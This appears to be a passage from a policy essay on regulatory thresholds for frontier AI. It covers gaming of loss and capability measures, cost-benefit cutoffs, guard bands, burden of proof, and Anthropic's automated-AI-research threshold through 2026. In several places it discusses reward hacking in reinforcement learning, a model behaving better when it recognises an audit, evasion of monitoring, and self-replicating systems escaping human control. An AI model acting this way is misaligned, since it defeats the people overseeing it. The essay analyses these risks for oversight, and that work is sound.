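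Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining, and proposed combining it with other measurements, so the disagreement is narrower than it appears. Kaplan also wants to keep loss as an early warning, and would add a capability score after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

They disagree more about what companies would do under a limit. Kaplan expects companies to switch to smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the time to find better ways to train models. Heavier reinforcement learning could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a badly designed task can reward a model for cheating, which more training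 then makes worse.

Kaplan supports this with automated audits of four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. The misalignment score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence that bigger pretrained models are safer, because it covers only four models from one company. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to identify the audit as a test, which may have improved its behaviour.

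OpenAI has evidence for the opposite worry, that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. Kaplan accepts this but thinks developers can also make the monitoring models stronger. Neither side has shown which danger is greater. If a limit does push developers towards reinforcement learning, though, whoever sets it should count the resulting risks as a drawback of the limit.

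When models gain capability by a new route that the proxy misses, the best fix is to measure capability after every stage of training. But a developer can get a capability score only once the model is finished, whereas training compute can be calculated before training starts and loss partway through. Benchmarks also miss abilities that nobody thought to test. A rule could use an early proxy to trigger a closer look and base the next step on the later measurements.

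The EU's compute threshold mostly determines who has to argue about whether a model poses systemic risk. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that it poses no such risk, so the maker of a huge but disappointing model can seek an exemption. Officials can designate a smaller model trained with heavy reinforcement learning as posing systemic risk.

### Gaming the measurement

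Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make a model's loss look worse than it is. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people have a reason to manipulate it. A developer could change how quickly the model learns at the end of pretraining, or train it partly towards an objective other than predicting the next token. Either change could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. A developer might do this without meaning to cheat, by choosing whichever method kept the model from reaching the cutoff.

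A developer could also get around a loss limit by changing how its model divides text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 72 nats on a passage of code. If the first divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second uses longer tokens and needs only 80, their losses per token are 72/100 = 0.72 and 72/80 = 0.90. Under a rule that stops models with a loss below 0.76, a company would have to stop the first model but not the second. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would close this loophole. Developers would also need a common test text, and an outside body would have to keep it secret so that nobody could train on it.

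Kaplan's more general fix is to choose a measure that is expensive to game. A company loses almost nothing by letting pretraining loss rise, because customers pay for a model that can write software and solve problems, not for a low loss. To get a low score on a broad test of capability, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor could catch the lie by testing the product.

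This argument is persuasive for products on sale but weaker for models that a company uses only internally. No customer will complain if the company tests such a model with poor tools, or stops testing before finding the model's best performance, and then reports a modest score. These models are also among the most worrying, because companies can use them to develop the next models. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best model it had released.

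Kaplan therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, with access much like an employee's, so that they can test unreleased models. The evaluators would need the company's best tools and enough time to use them. Otherwise, they might report that a model was below the cutoff when its own developers could get it to do much more.

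## Choosing where to put a cutoff

Even with full access and perfect tests, evaluators could only tell a regulator how autonomous a system is. The regulator would still have to choose the level at which a duty starts. The regulator can do this by comparing the harm the duty would prevent with the burden it would impose, without deciding where agency begins.

### When a duty is worth its cost

Let x be a system's autonomy on some scale, and let H(x) be the harm we should expect from it in a year, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose H(x) rises with x. A duty, such as keeping an engineer on call to stop the system, removes a share r of that harm and costs K a year. It is worth imposing on a system if r·H(x) is greater than K, so it should start at the level where

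r·H(x) = K.

Suppose expected harm doubles with each level, so H(x) = 2^x, and the duty costs 8 units and halves the harm. The cutoff goes where the harm prevented equals the cost, so 0.5 × 2^x = 8 and x = 4. At level 3 the company would spend 8 units to prevent 4 units of harm, and at level 5 it would spend 8 to prevent 16.

If the duty cost 16 units and still halved the harm, the cutoff would rise to 5. The same system could therefore be autonomous enough to trigger one duty but not another, so the question "how autonomous is too autonomous?" has no answer until someone specifies the duty.

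The legal scholar Adam Kolber makes a similar point about law in general in *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2021). He imagines a hundred women standing in order of height. You have to say where the tall ones begin, but nobody tells you whether "tall" means able to reach a certain shelf or able to play professional basketball. American jurors often face this kind of task. They may have to decide whether a killing was reckless enough to be murder rather than manslaughter, but courts usually don't tell them what sentence each carries. Kolber suggests deciding where to draw the line based on the consequences of each option.

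Kolber also warns against borrowing cutoffs from elsewhere. If one family grounds its children for a day and another for a month, the first family's standard for grounding is a poor guide for the second. A legislature would make this mistake if it decided who needs a licence by using a foreign definition of "autonomous system" that triggered only a labelling duty.

The calculation also works if the levels of autonomy are unevenly spaced, because only the harm at each level matters.

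### The cost of a misplaced line

The regulator will probably not put the line in exactly the right place. If it goes at 4.5 instead of 4, systems between the two levels escape a duty that would have been worth its cost. Suppose systems are spread evenly, with an average of one per level. The loss from a line at c, above 4, is then

loss = ∫ from 4 to c of (0.5 × 2^x − 8) dx.

A similar sum gives the loss from a cutoff set too low, which imposes the duty on systems where its burden outweighs the harm it prevents.

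| Where the line goes | Units lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 2.2 |
| 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 18.6 |

If the scale runs up to 8, the best cutoff gains about 141 units compared with having no duty. A cutoff at 4.5 gains about half a per cent less than the best one, and a cutoff at 5 gains about 2.5 per cent less.

A small mistake in placing the cutoff does little damage, because the duty's burdens and benefits nearly balance for systems close to the right line. A bigger mistake affects more systems and loses more on each, so doubling the mistake roughly quadruples the loss. In this example, setting the cutoff too high is also worse than setting it too low by the same amount, because harm grows faster at higher levels.

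Any cutoff between 3.4 and 4.5 loses less than one unit compared with the ideal point. Within that range, the regulator can choose a round number or a level that is easy to test, and may save more on inspections than it loses.

However, systems may not be spread evenly. If a hundred companies each sold a system at level 4.4, a cutoff at 4.5 would lose about 2.6 units on each system, or 256 in total. A cutoff can itself cause such a cluster, since companies have a reason to stay just below it. A regulator should therefore check how many systems are near a proposed cutoff before treating its exact position as unimportant.

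### When nobody knows the harm

The calculation needs an estimate of H(x), and any estimate for advanced AI may be badly wrong. Suppose officials think that harm is equally likely to be 2^x or 16 times as much. The right line would be 4 in the first case and 0 in the second. The average harm is 8.5 × 2^x, which puts the line at about 0.9, below the midpoint of 2. It is closer to 0 because the worse possibility contributes most of the expected harm.

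This still assumes that officials can say how likely each possibility is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical, uncertainty is high and some harms are hard to quantify. It mentions robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many plausible futures. A regulator could use this method to look for a cutoff that works tolerably well whether harm turns out to be low or high. The method remains largely untested for frontier AI, and someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include.

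### Does harm jump at some level of autonomy?

Small mistakes also cause large losses if harm jumps at some point. Suppose a heavier duty imposes a burden of 200 units and halves the harm, and harm suddenly increases by 1,000 units at level 6. The duty would prevent about 32 units of harm just below level 6 and about 532 just above it, so the cutoff belongs exactly at 6. Putting it at 6.5 loses about 170 units. Halving the mistake now only halves the loss, so a cutoff at 6.25 still loses about 84. A cutoff at 5.5 is as far off as one at 6.5 but loses only about 86.

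If the regulator knows only that the jump is somewhere between levels 5 and 7, with every point equally likely, this duty should start at about 5.7, where there is only about a 35 per cent chance that the jump has already happened. The cheaper duty from the earlier example would still start at 4, because it is worth its cost well before the jump.

Such a jump is most plausible at the point where an AI system can keep itself running and spread without human help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that autonomous replication differs from other dangerous capabilities because it lets systems operate beyond human control. The developer can monitor a model and shut it down as long as it runs only on the developer's computers, but not once it can reliably copy itself elsewhere. H then rises and r falls for any duty that depends on switching the system off, so that duty has to start before the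 jump.

The case against a jump is that the ability to self-replicate comes in parts and degrees. *The AI Risk Spectrum* itself reports that models could already rent cloud servers, write code that spreads itself and copy their own weights out of simple security setups. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives self-replication a seemingly all-or-nothing definition, deploying a complete working copy on other machines without supervision. However, it measures the risk by how often an agent completes the whole process, which could be 2 per cent of the time or 60. A copy might also last an hour or a year, and it might need someone else to pay for its computers.

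Both sides could be partly right, because a gradual change in ability can cause a sudden change in harm. Epidemics work this way. Suppose each copy of a system makes R new copies, on average, before somebody shuts it down. If R is less than 1, a single escaped system leads to an average total of 1/(1 − R) copies, including itself. That is 2 if R is 0.5, 10 if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99. If R is greater than 1, the copies can keep multiplying until they run out of computers or people find a better way to stop them.

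This makes a very steep rise in harm plausible, and for a regulator it hardly matters whether the rise is actually a jump. But R depends on the defenders as well as the system. If cloud companies checked their customers' identities more carefully, R might fall without any change to the models, so evaluators cannot locate the dangerous point by testing models alone. The argument also applies only to systems that can spread, so it is no reason to expect a jump when a company lets its coding model edit files without asking.

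### Limits on risk itself

Another approach is to decide how much risk is acceptable and derive the cutoff from that. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed this in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, when AI companies were starting to publish capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards. The companies had not said what likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. A risk threshold is an explicit limit on both. It might require that releasing a model not raise the probability of a cyberattack causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points.

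Other industries have such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues recommended setting capability thresholds for AI in three steps. A company or, ideally, a regulator chooses the acceptable level of risk. Experts then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm. Finally, they set the threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit. In the earlier example, a limit of 16 units of expected harm would give a threshold of level 4.

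A company that commits to a risk limit beforehand cannot so easily decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the limit also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, and those estimates are hard to check because there is little data on past incidents. Koessler and colleagues suggested assigning each step of a possible attack to a different assessor, so that no assessor estimates the overall risk. Because the estimates were so unreliable, they thought risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not strictly determine them.

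Copying a limit from another industry also does little to determine where the cutoff should go. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, a 100,000-fold difference. If harm doubles with each level of autonomy, that range spans nearly 17 levels, so a regulator could find a precedent for almost any cutoff.

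Many industries use two risk limits. Above the higher one, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, companies must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test deliberately gives harm more weight than cost. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than four times the benefit, the duty that costs 8 units would start at level 2 instead of 4.

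Progress since then has been uneven. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for standard severity scales, with bands such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 20 per cent for defining its risk tolerance. The company described severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how many thousands or explicitly link its capability thresholds to that description.

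Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that developers still mostly relied on capability thresholds. Unless these thresholds are linked to the likelihood and severity of particular harms, it is hard to justify a safeguard or decide how strong it should be. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm but, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out, doesn't specify how to combine them. Multiplying them, as H(x) does, treats a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths as equal to 10 certain deaths, though some people would consider the first much worse.

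Another problem is that companies often measure only the risk a new model adds. Ziosi and colleagues explain that developers use different baselines for this, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. Every release can then pass while the total risk keeps rising, as can happen under a review rule that compares each release only with the last one. A limit on total risk would catch this if somebody could estimate the total.

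*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that the threshold for requiring outside audits should balance reducing risk against allowing useful innovation. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This cutoff keeps up with the field without anyone having to revise a number. However, a system drops out of the definition when its competitors improve enough, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

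### Allowing for errors in the test

Suppose a law caps a system's true autonomy at 4. Evaluators have only a test score, which may be too high or too low. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a system that scores exactly 4 has about a 50 per cent chance of being over the limit.

Engineers deal with this by using a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the score at which they act. JCGM (2012), the standard guide to the subject from an international committee on measurement, gives the multiples of the standard deviation needed for various levels of assurance. For 95 per cent it is 1.64, so the highest passing score is

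4 − 1.64 × 0.5 = 3.18.

| Assurance that the true value is within the limit | Highest passing score |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.58 |
| 90% | 3.36 |
| 95% | 3.18 |
| 99% | 2.84 |
| 99.9% | 2.46 |

The passing score must be lower still if the system may change between tests. If its autonomy could grow by 0.1 a month and the tests are three months apart, it must score below about 2.9 for us to be equally confident that it will stay within the limit until the next test.

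Guard bands also exclude products that are within the limit. JCGM gives the example of a factory where 90 in every 100 resistors meet the specification. When the inspection uses a small guard band, only one bad resistor in the hundred gets through, but the factory also rejects 7 good ones, which make up 44 per cent of the 16 it rejects.

Using a quick test first and a more precise one for products near the limit reduces the amount of precise testing. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar approach in which developers may start with part of a benchmark and run all of it if the early scores are close to an area of concern.

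This kind of guard band covers only random errors. If evaluators use poor tools and consistently score systems one level too low, a system that is really at 4.1 will score about 3.1 and pass. Repeating the test would only make the evaluators more confident in the wrong answer.

### Counting the same error twice

A guard band makes sense when a law limits a system's true autonomy and officials want to be confident that the system is within the limit. There is no reason to add one to a cutoff already chosen by weighing costs and test errors. JCGM notes that the best rule can be calculated directly if the goal is to minimise cost and a suitable economic model is available.

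The duty that costs 8 units and halves the harm should start at 4 if the test is perfect. With the imperfect test, some systems are more autonomous than their scores indicate and others less so. Because harm doubles with each level, the underestimated systems add more harm than the overestimated ones subtract, so the average harm at a given score is about 6 per cent higher than with a perfect test. This moves the best cutoff to a score of about 3.9. The shift is small because wrongly exempting a system slightly above 4 does little damage.

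If an official then subtracted a guard band of 0.8, the duty would start at about 3.1. A company with that score would have to spend 8 units to prevent, on average, fewer than 5 units of harm. The calculation had already accounted for the possibility that the score was too low.

ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, explains that published limits often include a guard band (a safety margin), which makes a further one unnecessary. Extra margins could easily build up in AI regulation. A legislature might lower a limit from 5 to 4 to be safe, an agency might require a score below 3.2, and a cautious company might stop at 2.8. Each step seems prudent, but nobody has decided that 2.8 is the right limit. The legislature can prevent this by stating whether its limit already includes a margin.

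### Who has to prove what

Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. One version of a rule might cover systems "shown to be above 4", and another systems "not shown to be below 4". If showing this requires 95 per cent confidence, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the first version covers only systems that score above 4.82, while the second covers all those that score above 3.18. Only the second version covers systems that score between those numbers.

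METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at between 5 and 66 hours, so the same choice would determine whether the model needs an emergency plan under the two officials' 8-hour cutoff. Opus 4.6 is exempt if the officials require proof that a model is above the cutoff, but its developer has to write the plan if they require proof that a model is below it.

Before fining a driver for speeding, the authorities have to show that the driver broke the limit. In JCGM's example, the speed limit is 100 kilometres an hour and the radar has an uncertainty of 2 per cent. To be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only for a reading of at least 107. This margin above the limit, called a guard band, protects the driver. For a product that could injure its users, the margin normally goes on the other side of the limit, so that the maker has to show that the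 product is safe enough to sell.

Safety duties for AI seem closer to the second case. An unnecessary emergency plan wastes some money, while a missing one could make an accident much worse. The developer also has the model, the logs and the staff to run better tests, and it benefits from doing so under this version of the rule. If the developer halves the standard deviation to 0.25, the highest passing score rises from 3.18 to 3.59. Under a rule that requires proof that a system is above the cutoff, a developer gains from bad tests, since with a standard deviation of 1 the rule would cover only systems that scored above 5.64.

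Putting the burden of proof on the developer rewards it for getting a low score by testing the system badly, so an outsider needs to check the tests. The burden can also be unfair to a small company if no test it can afford is precise enough to show that its system is below the cutoff.

The two standards can work together. A law could require precautions for any system that its developer has not shown to be below the cutoff, as Anthropic does with some of its safeguards, but impose fines only if the regulator shows that the system is above it. The developer of a borderline system would then have to take precautions but would not be fined. ILAC describes a similar arrangement for laboratory tests, with "conditional pass" and "conditional fail" for results near the limit. It also expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before the laboratory takes the measurements, since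 either might prefer a different rule after seeing the result.

### Is the cutoff arbitrary?

A company whose system is at level 4.1 can still reasonably ask why it has to spend 8 units on the duty when a competitor at 3.9 spends nothing and sells almost the same product. The duty would prevent only a little less harm in the competitor's case, about 7.5 units compared with about 8.6 in the company's.

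The calculation gives a reason to put the line near 4, which the meaning of the word "agent" could not do. The exact number is still arbitrary in the milder sense, because the calculation does not show that 4 is better than 4.1 by enough to matter. But if the line were at 4.2, another company would make the same complaint. The regulator can choose whichever number in that region is convenient, as long as it announces the choice in advance and applies it to everyone.

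Engineers often do this openly. JCGM uses a factor of 4 to define a common index of measurement quality. It calls the factor arbitrary and chose it because it fits the way people already report their results. Kolber similarly accepts that a line that is easy to apply can be better than one that follows the law's purpose more closely. In the United States, police can generally arrest someone in public without a warrant if they have good reason to believe the person has committed a felony. The felony category is an imperfect guide to which crimes are serious enough to justify this, but an officer can apply it quickly.

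The more serious charge is that there is no reason to put the line anywhere in that region, and answering it takes evidence. Defenders of a statute that covers systems making ten changes in a row without approval would have to show that long runs of unapproved changes cause harm that the statute's duty would reduce. They would also have to show that a cutoff of two or two hundred would be clearly worse. If they chose ten because a favoured company's product makes nine, the charge succeeds even if ten falls within the acceptable range.

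The company at 4.1 also objects to the size of the step, which moving the line would not change. A poorly placed line may do society very little harm, but the company still has to pay the full 8 units. A legislature could reduce the step by phasing the duty in.

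## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has had to decide whether its own models have passed a cutoff of this kind. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023, Anthropic originally committed to bringing in stricter safeguards if a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. One of these capabilities was AI research. A model that could do researchers' work might speed up the development of its successors, and people could lose track of what those successors could do.

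### Replacing an entry-level researcher

In March 2025, Anthropic divided this capability into two levels, according to the policy's changelog (Anthropic, 2026). A model would reach the first, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the most pressing risks from a model that pursued the wrong goals and explaining how the company had dealt with them. It would also need its ASL-3 security measures, which aim to protect a model's weights from most thieves short of a well-resourced government.

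A model would reach the second level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth in training computation when better algorithms count as extra computation. Anthropic estimated that this growth had averaged about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A dramatic acceleration meant two years of growth at that rate in a single year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35). At a minimum, Anthropic would have to protect such a model against state-level hackers.

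The first level has no number and requires a model to "fully" automate a job, which is less definite than it sounds because a job is made up of many tasks. An entry-level researcher runs experiments and fixes code, but also learns from colleagues and gradually works out which ideas are worth trying. A model might do the first two very well and the others badly. It would not have fully automated the job, but the company might still stop hiring entry-level researchers because of the model and give the remaining tasks to senior staff.

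Anthropic first relied on automated tests, such as asking a model to make a training program run faster. A model that failed these tests could not replace a researcher, but passing them was much weaker evidence that it could, because they covered only short, well-defined parts of the job. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of these tests, so the company relied mainly on surveying its staff. None of the 16 people surveyed thought that better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff had answered similarly in an earlier survey about Opus 4.5, although the median heavy user reported getting about twice as much done.

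Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first threshold. But it admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

METR (2026) later reviewed a risk report from the same month, which used a staff survey as part of its case that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. The sample size alone is a serious limitation, because if 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, as many as 17 per cent of the staff could still say yes, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

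METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied partly on its own tests and partly on the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field since its release. The second kind of evidence is useful to a reviewer in May, but it doesn't yet exist when a company is deciding in February whether to release a model.

### Doing the duty without deciding

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. This made the decision about whether a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold matter less, because such a report serves much the same purpose as the affirmative case the threshold would have required. Anthropic wrote one for Opus 4.6, although it maintained that the model was below the threshold. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version and thought it generally represented the evidence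 clearly.

The company had in effect put the burden of proof on itself. It had also replaced a hard question with an easier one, since people can often tell that one model is clearly more capable than another without knowing whether either could do a researcher's job. Because Opus 4.5 remained the point of comparison, a long run of small improvements would eventually trigger the duty.

This worked because the duty was easy to meet. It required staff time to write a report, and ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic had already had in place for relevant models since May 2025. The second threshold called for protecting a model's weights against the most capable governments. A company acting alone may be unable to do that, so it could not adopt the protection "just in case".

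### The zone of ambiguity

Two weeks after publishing the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. In announcing it, Anthropic (2026) admitted that capability levels set in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company often could not tell whether they had passed them, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity".

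Its example was biology, where Anthropic's models had come to pass most of the quick tests of knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, since making a weapon also takes practical laboratory skill. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

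Most of this seems to be ignorance, which better and faster experiments could reduce. Researchers could learn a good deal about how much a model helps by watching a thousand amateurs try to grow a harmless microbe, half of them with the model's help. But no trial would settle how much help counts as dangerous, and researchers might still disagree about that.

Version 3.0 of the policy relies less on all-or-nothing thresholds. It requires Anthropic to publish a risk report on all its deployed models every three to six months. The report explains how the models' capabilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards fit together, and assesses the overall risk. In some circumstances outside experts must review it. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from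 what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Critics charged that Anthropic had loosened its commitments just as they were about to become burdensome. Under the old policy, Anthropic could not proceed with a model that crossed a threshold until the matching safeguards were in place. The new roadmap's goals are explicitly not "hard commitments", and Anthropic says of the policy's stricter recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Chris Painter of METR worried that, without tripwires, danger might rise slowly and never set off an alarm, which is the problem of small steps that the policy had been designed to prevent.

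Anthropic said it made the change because the thresholds were ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for the highest levels were very hard for one company to achieve. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

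The last reason is the strongest, because a promise to do the impossible protects nobody. Critics, however, thought Anthropic had given up a promise to stop if the safeguards proved impossible, which would protect people. Ambiguity is a much weaker reason for the change. If Anthropic can't tell whether a model has crossed a line, it can treat the model as though it had, as it did with Opus 4.6, so it doesn't need to weaken the duty. Anthropic's point was more that its uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments and competitors to act, and persuading them had been one of the policy's aims.

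### Two years of progress in one

Version 3.0 kept a threshold for automated AI research, which a model would meet if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers soon noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. In April 2026, version 3.1 specified the first meaning.

Doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power for experiments. Suppose the pace of progress is

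pace = √(R × C),

where R is the researchers' output and C is the computing power available. If R doubles and C stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4. Researchers would have to become four times as productive to double it.

By the summer, whether Anthropic had passed the threshold depended on which of the two meanings was used. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output under every economic model considered. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. If Kwa was right, Anthropic had already passed the threshold in one sense, but people had barely begun to debate whether it had done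 so in the other.

Anthropic removed the ambiguity between the two meanings with a clearer sentence. According to Zinner, the policy's threshold can now be met in two ways. The first requires a model that could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff for a similar price, a far higher bar than replacing an entry-level researcher. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the usual pace of progress, compared with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration.

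This second route changed what the threshold applies to. Whether a model can do an entry-level researcher's job depends on that particular model, but the pace of progress depends on a company's whole research programme, including its staff, computers and several generations of models.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that its models had not reached the threshold, and that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It then let METR examine the claim. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the risk report, but most of the relevant researchers at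 both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

METR published its larger study on the same day, November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and the use of AI.

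The main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

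Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Cotra thought, after reading the report alongside Anthropic's policy, that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

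### Meeting a threshold by expecting to

An answer came five days later in the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering. Zinner compares three versions of it. In the original, from October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it reported that it had determined it had met the threshold. The company was relying on its general pace of progress and on how it expected later models to perform, not on observations of its current ones.

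A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's safety tests, had said that Anthropic did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card is about one model, while the prospectus is about the direction of the company's research.

If Anthropic can act on what it expects, it can bring in safeguards in time. Waiting for a clear trend in test scores would make them late, because the scores show an acceleration only after the research behind the models is finished. But acting on expectations leaves outsiders with very little to check. The prospectus names no future models and gives no figure or date for the expected acceleration. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not describe them, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most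 informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster too.

The determination appeared in a prospectus, which may also matter. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of a prospectus, so its lawyers have a reason to include anything that might be true. Someone drafting a system card has no equally strong reason to announce that a threshold has been met. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

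Meeting the threshold requires less of Anthropic than reaching AI R&D-5 would have under the 2025 policy. Anthropic plans to record all its critical AI development and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, to pursue ambitious security research, and to assess its models' alignment systematically. It also aimed to outperform the combined efforts of its bug-bounty participants in finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal for its biological weapons safeguards on October 6, nearly three months early. Since the determination, the company has also announced a short waiting period before new models may help to improve their successors, and a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

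### Which doubts would more data remove?

Anthropic's determination is based on a forecast, so it does not settle whether the pace had doubled by autumn 2026. People disagree about that for several reasons, and better measurement would help with only some of them.

Part of the doubt is statistical noise. If we treat METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability curve with its middle at 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Data from more models would narrow the interval, but errors of this kind shrink roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so distinguishing 1.9 from 2 would take more than fifty times as many models from the same period. Choosing sensible safeguards doesn't require that much precision, because a company improving its models 1.9 times as fast needs nearly the same safeguards as one improving them twice as fast.

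The choice of method makes a larger difference. The various estimates do not all use the same models or the same comparison:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| Private August risk report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR, across alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |

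Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains one of these gaps. It reports that METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October. The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

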